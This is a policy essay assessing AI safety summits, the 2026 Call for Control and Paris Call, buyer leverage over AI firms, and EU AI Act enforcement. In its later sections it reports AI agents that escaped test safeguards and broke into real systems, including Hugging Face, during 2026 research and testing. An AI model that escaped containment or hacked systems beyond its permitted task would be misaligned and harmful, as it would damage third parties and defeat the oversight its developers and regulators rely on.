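The critics are right that no AI summit has created a legal right or a binding limit on AI, and that the last two did little about the most dangerous systems. But without the Bletchley summit, the first international scientific report on advanced AI would probably have come about two years later, and without the Seoul summit, fewer companies would have written safety frameworks. Defenders, however, also credit the summits with work that had already begun.

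### Too vague to protect anyone?

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, called the New Delhi Declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The United States signed in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris, and Kak took this as evidence that the AI industry approved of the text and that the public would gain little from it.

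The American signature is weak evidence, because the government also had export reasons for signing. The wording is stronger evidence. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, lists what governments left out, including enforceable safety standards, shared research plans, and ways to deal with bias, misuse of surveillance and job losses. They did not even mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to open in Geneva that July. Mentioning them would have required no spending, but the United States might then have refused to sign.

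Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, gave the best reply when he told the same reporters that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build on them to create binding law. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, accepts that getting 89 parties to agree produced broad, generic language, but considers the declaration more significant because AI models had recently improved so much. That improvement could equally support Kak's criticism, since a general text becomes less adequate as the technology advances.

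Russell's reply applies better to the Seoul summit than to the New Delhi one. Companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks, and legislators could later turn that promise into a legal duty. The New Delhi Declaration contains almost nothing that legislators could use in this way.

### Voluntary pledges in place of rights

Amnesty International argues in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that summits have proven "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". It bases this partly on its own research in India, where it investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad in 2021 and documented in 2024 how an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. Amnesty wants governments to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.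 JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that Amnesty also argues voluntary pledges cannot ensure that people get a remedy.

Someone who loses a food ration through a computer error needs to find out why, reach an official who can fix the mistake and, if that fails, go to court. Nobody at the New Delhi summit promised any of this. The problem would grow if AGI caused sudden job losses, because ministries would have to process huge numbers of new claims and would probably automate many of the decisions.

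However, a summit could not have restored anyone's rations in Telangana. India can give its citizens a right of appeal without any other country's consent, so the Indian authorities deserve more of the blame than the summit does. But the host could have invited governments to promise that by a fixed date people would be able to challenge automated welfare decisions. Willing countries could have made that pledge together, as groups of countries did with "gift baskets" at the nuclear summits. The pledge would have been voluntary, but citizens could have checked whether their government had kept it.

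### Who had a voice in New Delhi?

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that companies captured the New Delhi summit while organisers pushed civil society aside. Attendance seems to suggest the opposite. The summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, and was the first people could attend without an invitation.

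People could attend the summit without having much influence on it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. Nelson spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

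Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had warned of similar problems a month earlier in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*. They noted that previous hosts had set aside the second day for closed meetings between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present. Companies also did business in New Delhi. According to Nolan, OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new data centre business at the Indian company TCS, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru.

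Some of the exclusion looks more like poor organisation than favouritism. Perrigo reports that organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty. Being kept out that day probably made little difference to the declaration, because the draft EU officials had circulated on 10 February was already almost the same as the final text. Campaigners would have needed to influence earlier drafts. A more serious complaint than a badly placed panel came from digital rights groups, who said the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight, according to JURIST.

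Companies need to take part in summits, since governments could not have obtained the Seoul pledge without them. Many of the same companies signed the pledges in Seoul and New Delhi but accepted much more demanding terms in Seoul, so their presence alone cannot explain the weaker result in New Delhi. The Indian government also asked for less, perhaps because it wanted the companies' investment.

Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help write the agenda for the Geneva summit. They also want support for participants who would struggle with visas or the high cost of staying in the city.

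### The neglect of frontier risk

In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris summit, Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. He expected AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

Safety groups were just as critical. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" for international collaboration. The institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote for RUSI that discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Participants hastily arranged their own sessions in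 hotels around the city on security threats and company safety frameworks.

The pattern continued in New Delhi, where the group AI Safety Connect held its own event on frontier risks. Its co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and feared that safety was disappearing from their agendas too, Asianet Newsable reported.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs an American AI company that could gain from policies that hold back Chinese rivals. Those policies would also make China less likely to sign a joint text on security risks. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who does not sell AI models, described the same neglect, and the wording of the later declarations supports both accounts.

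Other experts welcomed the change of subject. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green were glad governments had moved away from talk of existential threats, although they too considered the summit a missed opportunity. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, has attended all four summits. In the interview *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he discussed whether the series had lost its focus and argued that a global conversation about AI's risks has to include what people stand to gain, especially those who may never have enough good doctors. This is a good reason to widen the agenda, but not to drop frontier risk from it. Cuéllar also thinks people still don't take loss of control seriously enough.

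The critics want different things from a summit. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that the agreements at Bletchley and Seoul focused on a narrow set of future risks and gave much less attention to work, competition and children's safety. Hodes wants summits to return to those future risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals, because combining extreme risk with growth and inclusion would weaken the results on all of them. A host cannot satisfy all these critics by choosing a different subject, but it could answer more of them by asking for commitments that outsiders can check, whatever the subject.

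### Do summits delay laws?

A vague declaration does little harm if nothing better was possible, but it could make things worse if it let leaders put off passing a law. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that voluntary schemes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. They also ask whether campaigners should attend summits, since campaigners have more power to challenge companies in national politics and in local disputes over data centres.

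Britain's record fits this criticism. Shortly before hosting the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. Three years later, Parliament had still not passed a law requiring frontier companies to test their models for catastrophic risks. But Sunak already preferred to wait, so the summit may have made his position easier to defend without changing it. India's government also favoured light regulation before its summit in New Delhi. Deshmukh and colleagues quote government guidelines, issued before the summit, that asked regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes".

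Elsewhere, summits did not stop legislators from passing AI laws. EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, and California's governor signed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit. The best evidence that summits delay laws would be a government that planned a law and shelved it because of a summit. Ministers would rarely admit to that, so the lack of a clear example does not disprove the charge, but it does mean the charge rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

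Deshmukh and colleagues themselves see some value in attending summits. They observe that Bletchley's emphasis on future dangers provoked a heated debate about the harm AI was already doing. They similarly hoped to use the New Delhi summit to challenge the industry's account of what AI is for.

### What do defenders say?

Konstantinos Komaitis, who wrote DFRLab's commentary, replies that earlier summits were never designed to produce binding international standards. He calls summits "catalysts for what follows". Judging a summit by its purpose is fair, but this defence works only if something follows. Komaitis also says that a declaration is only as good as its follow-through, and that the New Delhi summit created no means of enforcement.

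The fullest defence comes from Velasco and colleagues, who include people involved in organising earlier summits. They wrote it before the Paris summit, although it reached a public research archive only in 2026, so they had seen only Bletchley and Seoul. They credit the series with three strengths:

- It filled a gap, because no other international forum concentrated on the most advanced AI.
- It met often enough to keep up pressure on companies, as with the Seoul deadline.
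- It attracted heads of government, which encouraged companies and ministries to take safety more seriously.

The first two strengths had weakened by New Delhi, because the agenda had widened and the gaps between summits had grown. Velasco and colleagues had foreseen some of this, warning that political attention could fade and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the first ones. Their argument is therefore a better defence of Bletchley and Seoul than of the whole series.

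Cuéllar takes a longer view. He points to the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer. All three took many international meetings, including some that seemed to achieve nothing at the time.

The ozone example fits Cuéllar's argument best. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to binding cuts. So a weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. But the Vienna Convention was a treaty with a procedure for adding stricter rules, and AI declarations are not treaties. Velasco and colleagues attribute some of Montreal's success to its clearly defined scope, whereas the scope of AI summits has become less clearly defined. Cuéllar also chose three successes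 as his examples, and many diplomatic meetings have produced no results.

He considers the institutes, the UN panel, the companies' safety plans and the laws in California and New York to be real but incomplete progress, and he does not claim that the AI summits have finished their work. Nobody can yet be confident that companies test every dangerous model before using it, and countries have no common framework to prevent a race to automate warfare. He was encouraged that the American testing institute survived the change of government in Washington.

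A forum that includes rivals may also be useful before a crisis. Ó hÉigeartaigh praised Britain and France for bringing American and Chinese representatives to their summits, and hoped that other countries could build on this. The possible benefit is large compared with the cost. If there were a 10% chance of an AI crisis that would do CHF 10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be CHF 1 billion. The Geneva summit, at about CHF 6 million, would then pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.6%.

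That calculation holds only if the right people attend and can work together afterwards. IAPS reported that China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi than to Paris, perhaps partly because of the New Year holiday. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that nothing forces a global conversation. If he is right, there is a strong case for keeping those two governments in contact, but a weaker case for doing so through a huge public summit.

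### What would have happened without the summits?

A result that follows a summit might have happened anyway, especially if the work had started before the summit or someone else was likely to do it.

| Result | What would probably have happened without summits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI taskforce | The government would have created it, but perhaps with less focus on safety | Very high on its creation, moderate on its focus |
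| US executive order of 2023 | President Biden would have signed a similar order, perhaps slightly later | High |
| Company safety frameworks | Leading laboratories would have written them, but fewer other companies would have | Moderate |
| International AI Safety Report | No comparable report for about two more years | Fairly high |

The British government announced its AI Foundation Model Taskforce and the taskforce's £100 million in funding on 24 April 2023, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). Sunak did not announce the Bletchley summit until June, so the summit can hardly have prompted the original decision. UKAuthority reported that the government at first planned an early focus on public services.

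The taskforce turned towards safety in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair. A key part of its job was now to advance safety research before the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth invited researchers to help spend the £100 million on AI safety and prepare for the summit.

The summit probably sped up this change in emphasis by giving the new team a deadline, but Sunak's growing concern about AI could explain both the summit and the change. The AI Security Institute's initial funding therefore came from an earlier decision, while its safety mission came at least partly from the preparations for Bletchley.

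Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required AI developers to share safety results with the government, according to the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*. The White House had said in July that it was already preparing an order, so the summit may not have prompted it.

Pressure from within the administration was also strong. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the White House did not want to move "at a normal government pace". The summit may have affected the order's date, because the American delegation would have wanted something to announce, but there is little reason to think it changed much of its content.

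Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit but about three months after Sunak had announced it. The meeting itself therefore could not have caused the framework, but preparations for it could have. Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before companies signed the Seoul pledge. It may have been planning one anyway, or it may have wanted one ready for Seoul.

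A rough estimate is that the Seoul summit led six companies to publish frameworks: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. This assumes that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have published theirs anyway. The estimate could be too low if Amazon or Meta needed the deadline, or too high if expected laws or worried customers would have persuaded some of the other six. But because the frameworks clustered around the deadline, the summit probably prompted at least one of them.

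The case for the summits is strongest for the scientific report, because governments commissioned it at Bletchley and its first interim edition appeared six months later. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the report had reached its second full edition. The UN General Assembly had only just confirmed the 40 members of its own scientific panel on AI, Free Malaysia Today reported.

Britain might have paid for a similar review without a summit, but it would have struggled to get China and more than two dozen other countries to nominate experts without first bringing their governments together. Governments therefore probably got a shared account of the evidence roughly two years sooner because of the summit, although there is still little sign that it changed their policies.

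## Can a smaller group of willing countries do more?

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments, acting within seven weeks of each other, wrote stronger texts on frontier AI than 89 countries had in New Delhi. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders signed in September, asks for compulsory testing and an international institution. In November, governments and companies jointly signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither text has a deadline or a penalty, and the United States and China were not among the first signatories of either.

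### From a lunch at Evian to two appeals

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had taken both offline, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). European leaders had just seen how quickly the US government could cut off their access.

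President Emmanuel Macron was glad that American officials saw the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He promised a platform where "some democracies" would define common standards, and said the work would be finished in September, according to Medias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. Over lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the leaders for an international forum to set testing standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, thought the consensus was "we need something".

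In August the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted developers to evaluate models before release and monitor them afterwards, and he wanted incidents reported and information shared between states, according to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*. All four ideas reappeared in the Paris Call.

Of the ten AI companies that KSAT names as attending the Evian lunch, all but Google DeepMind and Meta signed the Paris Call five months later. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Evian meeting as part of its groundwork, along with the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control.

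The link is weaker for governments. France and Canada were the only G7 members among the first six states to sign, and Bahrain, which also signed, hardly fits Macron's description of a group of democracies. The Call for Control was mainly a response to AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computers that summer, and owes less to Evian.

### What did leaders ask for in the Call for Control?

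Finland and Norway led the appeal, which opened on 21 September as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The first 22 signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, and the number of states later grew to 32. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the AI summit in 2028. France, Britain and Switzerland were not among the first signatories.

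The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience.

They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. A company can test its own models but can't require its competitors to test theirs, so only a government can make testing mandatory. None of the 32 states promised to pass such a law, though any of them could do so at home.

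They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That access would help the many poor countries that have no testers, but someone would have to fund it.

The leaders' boldest request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. Governments had no such arrangement in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, which they have not done. The institution would also need staff, money and access to models, none of which the leaders offered.

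The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Enthusiasm was limited even among signatories. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading the international effort, he pointed to proposed domestic rules on chatbots and C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's safety research.

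Finland and Norway followed up quickly. On 30 October they hosted a video meeting on keeping advanced AI under control, after which Barrot called for common rules and ways to make sure people obey them, according to elbalad.news' *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. No AI summit has held a follow-up meeting of ministers within six weeks.

### What did governments and companies promise in Paris?

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, some of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Others have signed since. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images, so their signatures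 matter much less for AGI than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind an international response to frontier risk. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, but in a separate document from the governments'. In Paris, companies and governments signed the same text and accepted different duties. The fullest account of these duties is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

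The signatories will create a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, drawing on the international network of AI institutes. Tests will cover hacking, loss of control, and help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

A ministry with no testers of its own could use the repository to compare two models before buying one. It would learn less about the worst dangers, because a government that found a model could help build a weapon would keep that secret. The results would also need to come from comparable tests, which the institutes have found hard to design.

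**Incident alerts.** Companies and governments promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated system for international cooperation. They set no time limit for reporting, though California's legislators did. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. Whistleblowers could reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, but France cannot protect an employee in San Francisco from being fired under American law.

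Developers promised to set up ways of interrupting their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a stronger promise, to shut systems down when things go wrong. The difference matters because a company can build a shutdown mechanism and then hesitate to use it while customers depend on the model. The Seoul promise to hold back an unsafe model applies earlier than a shutdown mechanism, which cannot stop downloaded copies of open-weight models.

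Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Suppose an American company's AI agent, running in a Finnish data centre for a Dutch customer, disables a Canadian hospital. The hospital might have to sue in the United States, Finland or the Netherlands, and the developer, the data centre and the customer could each blame the others. A clear rule would help victims and give companies a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. It would need new legislation, or a treaty if courts were to treat such cases the same way everywhere.

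### Bridgetown and Manchester

Participants at a summit in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, called on 23 November 2026 for a multilateral framework on AI risk, short of a treaty, within a year. The deadline is the best feature of the call, because anyone can check in November 2027 whether the framework exists. Governments missed their Seoul deadline, but they could meet this one by naming a drafter early in 2027.

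Britain wants to reach agreement through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" has four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. The first three resemble the Paris promises, but the fourth is an aspiration that inspectors could not check.

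Burnham joined the Paris meeting by video, but Britain was not among the six states that signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also took part and stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Accounts of Japan's position differ, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the first to endorse the text.

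The G20 has two advantages over Macron's group. The United States and China are both members, and its leaders and finance ministers control budgets that AI ministers do not. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the compact. Britain has an alternative, because its AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Willing countries could adopt these standards even if the leaders never agreed on a compact.

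| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 states and the European Commission at first, then 32 states and the Commission | Six states and ten companies at first, then more | None yet | None yet |
| Absentees | The United States and China, on the first list | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Not yet known | Not yet known; Britain is seeking support across the G20 |
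| Specific duties | None for signatories, only requests | Companies disclose risks, admit evaluators and build shutdown mechanisms; governments open whistleblower channels and clarify liability | Still to be negotiated | Four proposed guardrails |
| Deadline | None | None | November 2027 for the framework | Britain's 2027 presidency |
| Checks | None, but leaders want to explore an institution that could verify | A public repository of test results, with no body to check compliance | Still to be negotiated | Independent experts, if governments agree |

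### Why the small groups did not go further

A coalition can start with the text it wants and see who will sign. Suppose texts are rated from 0 (good wishes) to 10 (binding limits with inspections), and the strongest text each of fifty governments would sign varies evenly along that scale. A text of strength 6 would get about 20 signatures, whereas a text that all fifty must sign would have a strength close to 0.

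The two appeals partly fit this pattern. More than 30 states endorsed the idea of an institution that could verify safety, which the negotiators in New Delhi would never have accepted. But the six states in Paris could have gone much further. For example, they could have agreed, without asking the United States or China, to warn one another within 24 hours of a serious incident.

The declaration's terms are probably weak partly because Macron wants more countries to join. ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026) reports that France will seek to extend the commitments to the United States and others. Demanding terms would make this harder. But a coalition that keeps its text weak to attract other countries gives up its main advantage over a universal summit, and gains nothing if they stay away. The six could avoid this by leaving the declaration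 open to everyone and adding a stricter agreement among themselves, as groups of countries did with "gift baskets" at the nuclear summits.

Governments may also be cautious about holding companies they support to their promises. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, recently announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Global News reports. Macron wants to mobilise about €50 billion over five years to keep Mistral at the frontier, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). Both companies signed the Paris Call. If either broke its promises, the government responsible for holding it to account would have a large financial or political stake in its success.

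### Are the critics right about the Paris Call?

The French safety organisation CeSIA says the Paris Call is too weak because it sets no shared risk limits. Two companies could find that their models give equally dangerous help to a novice making a virus, publish the results in the same format, and reach opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promises.

Defenders of the text can reply that governments need comparable tests before they can set common limits, and that a public repository would at least expose such a disagreement. Tests do have to come first, but this defence would be more convincing if the signatories had said when they would move from tests to limits. They had little excuse for not setting a date, since the institutes had already been working on comparable tests for two years.

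Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content but told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. The record since Seoul only partly supports him. Several companies weakened their pledges, but legislators made safety frameworks compulsory.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, wants governments to enforce existing law first. This is a strong objection for France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act already places duties on developers. Officials who spend months negotiating a voluntary evaluation framework have less time to use the inspection powers they already have. The objection is weaker for Canada and Bahrain, which are outside the EU, and no national law can require all the signatories to share warnings with one another. The EU members could best answer AlgorithmWatch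 by enforcing the Act and offering the results to the other signatories for publication in the repository.

The missing signatures are a bigger problem. Google, which runs one of the leading laboratories, did not sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to keep burdensome promises if a close rival has made none. No Chinese developer was among the first ten companies to sign either.

Macron can reply that American companies signed even though their government did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the US government was at least willing to listen. But OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and whether they can do so depends partly on the White House, which has already restricted foreign access to new models twice in 2026. If it did so again, the companies would have to choose between the Paris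 Call and their own government, and they would almost certainly obey their government.

The coalition gave safety specialists a better hearing than the New Delhi summit had. AI Safety Connect, which had to hold its own event on frontier risks in New Delhi, signed the Paris Call, as did Bengio's research organisation LawZero and the French group SaferAI.

### Could buyers make the others sign?

Macron has suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access. Signing would remain voluntary in theory, but a company that refused could not sell its AI in the participating countries.

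Countries have some leverage as buyers of AI. At Evian, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté* reports that he now speaks of a coalition of "independent and democratic nations" that would include Europe, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Australia. Any developer would find it hard to abandon a market of that size.

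How much a coalition could demand of an AI developer depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving the coalition's markets. For example, if a company made a profit of €100 million a month, €25 million of it in the coalition's countries, it would do better to accept independent testing that cost €5 million a month than to leave. It would do better to leave than to slow its research worldwide at a cost of €30 million a month, unless the coalition grew to account for €40 million of the profit. A coalition could therefore probably use market access to secure tests and incident reports soon, but it would have to be much larger to secure a pause.

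The threat also has to be believable, so buyers must be able to manage without the product. Macron's plan for Mistral would help by creating another supplier, with a gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028. But on 3 December Macron admitted that making progress is very difficult without TSMC and Nvidia, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia, an American one, designs many of them. A European alternative that runs on American-designed chips gives buyers only limited independence from Washington.

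Changing suppliers is slow even when a substitute exists. France announced in June that it would replace the American data analysis company Palantir, which it had used for about ten years, with the French competitor ChapsVision. The economy minister expected the switch to happen in 2027, probably, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. If hospitals and ministries come to rely as heavily on a frontier model, a threat to ban it will become less believable each year. A coalition that wants to use its buying power should therefore set conditions early.

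The Netherlands has a rarer kind of leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Restricting sales of these machines would put pressure on every frontier developer, but it would also hurt TSMC, on which Europe depends. The machines contain American components, so the United States could retaliate against ASML directly.

American retaliation is the most likely reason a market access rule would fail. Before the Evian meeting, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its tax on big technology companies. Canada had given up a similar tax the year before to save its trade talks with the United States, Medias24 reports. A rule that shut out Google or Meta could provoke the same response, harming wine growers over a dispute about AI. The coalition would need to agree beforehand on how to support any member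 the United States singled out.

Washington could also divide the buyers by offering some of them access to advanced American models. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies such access for cyber defence. A government worried about attacks on its hospitals might well accept the offer and leave the coalition.

Even a united coalition's rule could fail if it covered only models on sale, because a company could comply while using a more dangerous model for its own research. The coalition would have to require developers selling any model in its member countries to let evaluators examine their strongest internal models. The terms would also have to be precise. If companies only had to accept principles as loose as those in the Paris Call, Google and Meta could sign and change very little.

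The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer advanced models in Europe to meet safety duties, so Macron's idea would mainly extend this approach to countries outside the EU. Those countries could start by requiring independent testing and incident reports in their own government contracts. This would need less new law than a ban on sales and would be harder to portray as an attack on American trade.

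Governments could also start with AI products for children. Macron told *Les Echos* that companies would accept the principle of independent audit and certification before children use their models, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were to join a charter on this, and France plans to propose European rules and press the United States and Canada to follow. Tests for harm to children are very different from tests for hacking or biological weapons, but the governments would gain inspectors, contracts and a procedure for refusing a model. They would also learn whether Google and Meta would accept inspection to avoid losing customers.

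## What can laws, standing institutions and direct talks do that summits cannot?

A summit cannot force a company to do anything, check whether a country is keeping its promises, or respond to an emergency within hours. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to force AI companies to answer questions and fix problems. No institution can yet verify what laboratories in rival countries are doing. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but by early December neither had announced that the channel was working.

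### What can the EU do to a company?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Officials can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

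The AI Office usually starts by asking for information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives misleading or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

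In May, before these powers took effect, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal right to demand access. The EU now has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but it needs comparable testers to use them well. The AI Office is adding 38 staff, far fewer than the number of technical experts at AISI.

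### The dispute over research models

The incidents of July 2026 are the first serious test of the EU's powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

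The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from tests. The answer matters most for OpenAI, because its own technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out.

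Andrš thinks the Act may still apply to models that a company never releases. Pistillo (2025) examines four legal arguments for this in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. One is that the Act might apply to a model run in California if the company's staff in Dublin use the results, because the output might then count as used in the EU. Another possible argument is that a company puts a model into service, and so loses the research exemption, when its own employees start to rely on it.

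The Commission has a simpler argument. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks from the development, sale and use of those models. It would be odd for the Act to impose that duty and then exempt all development. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

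The companies can reply that one of the Act's introductory recitals excludes models used for "purely internal processes" if they are not essential to a customer's service and do not affect people's rights. A court would have to decide whether a test that ends in a break-in at another company still counts as purely internal.

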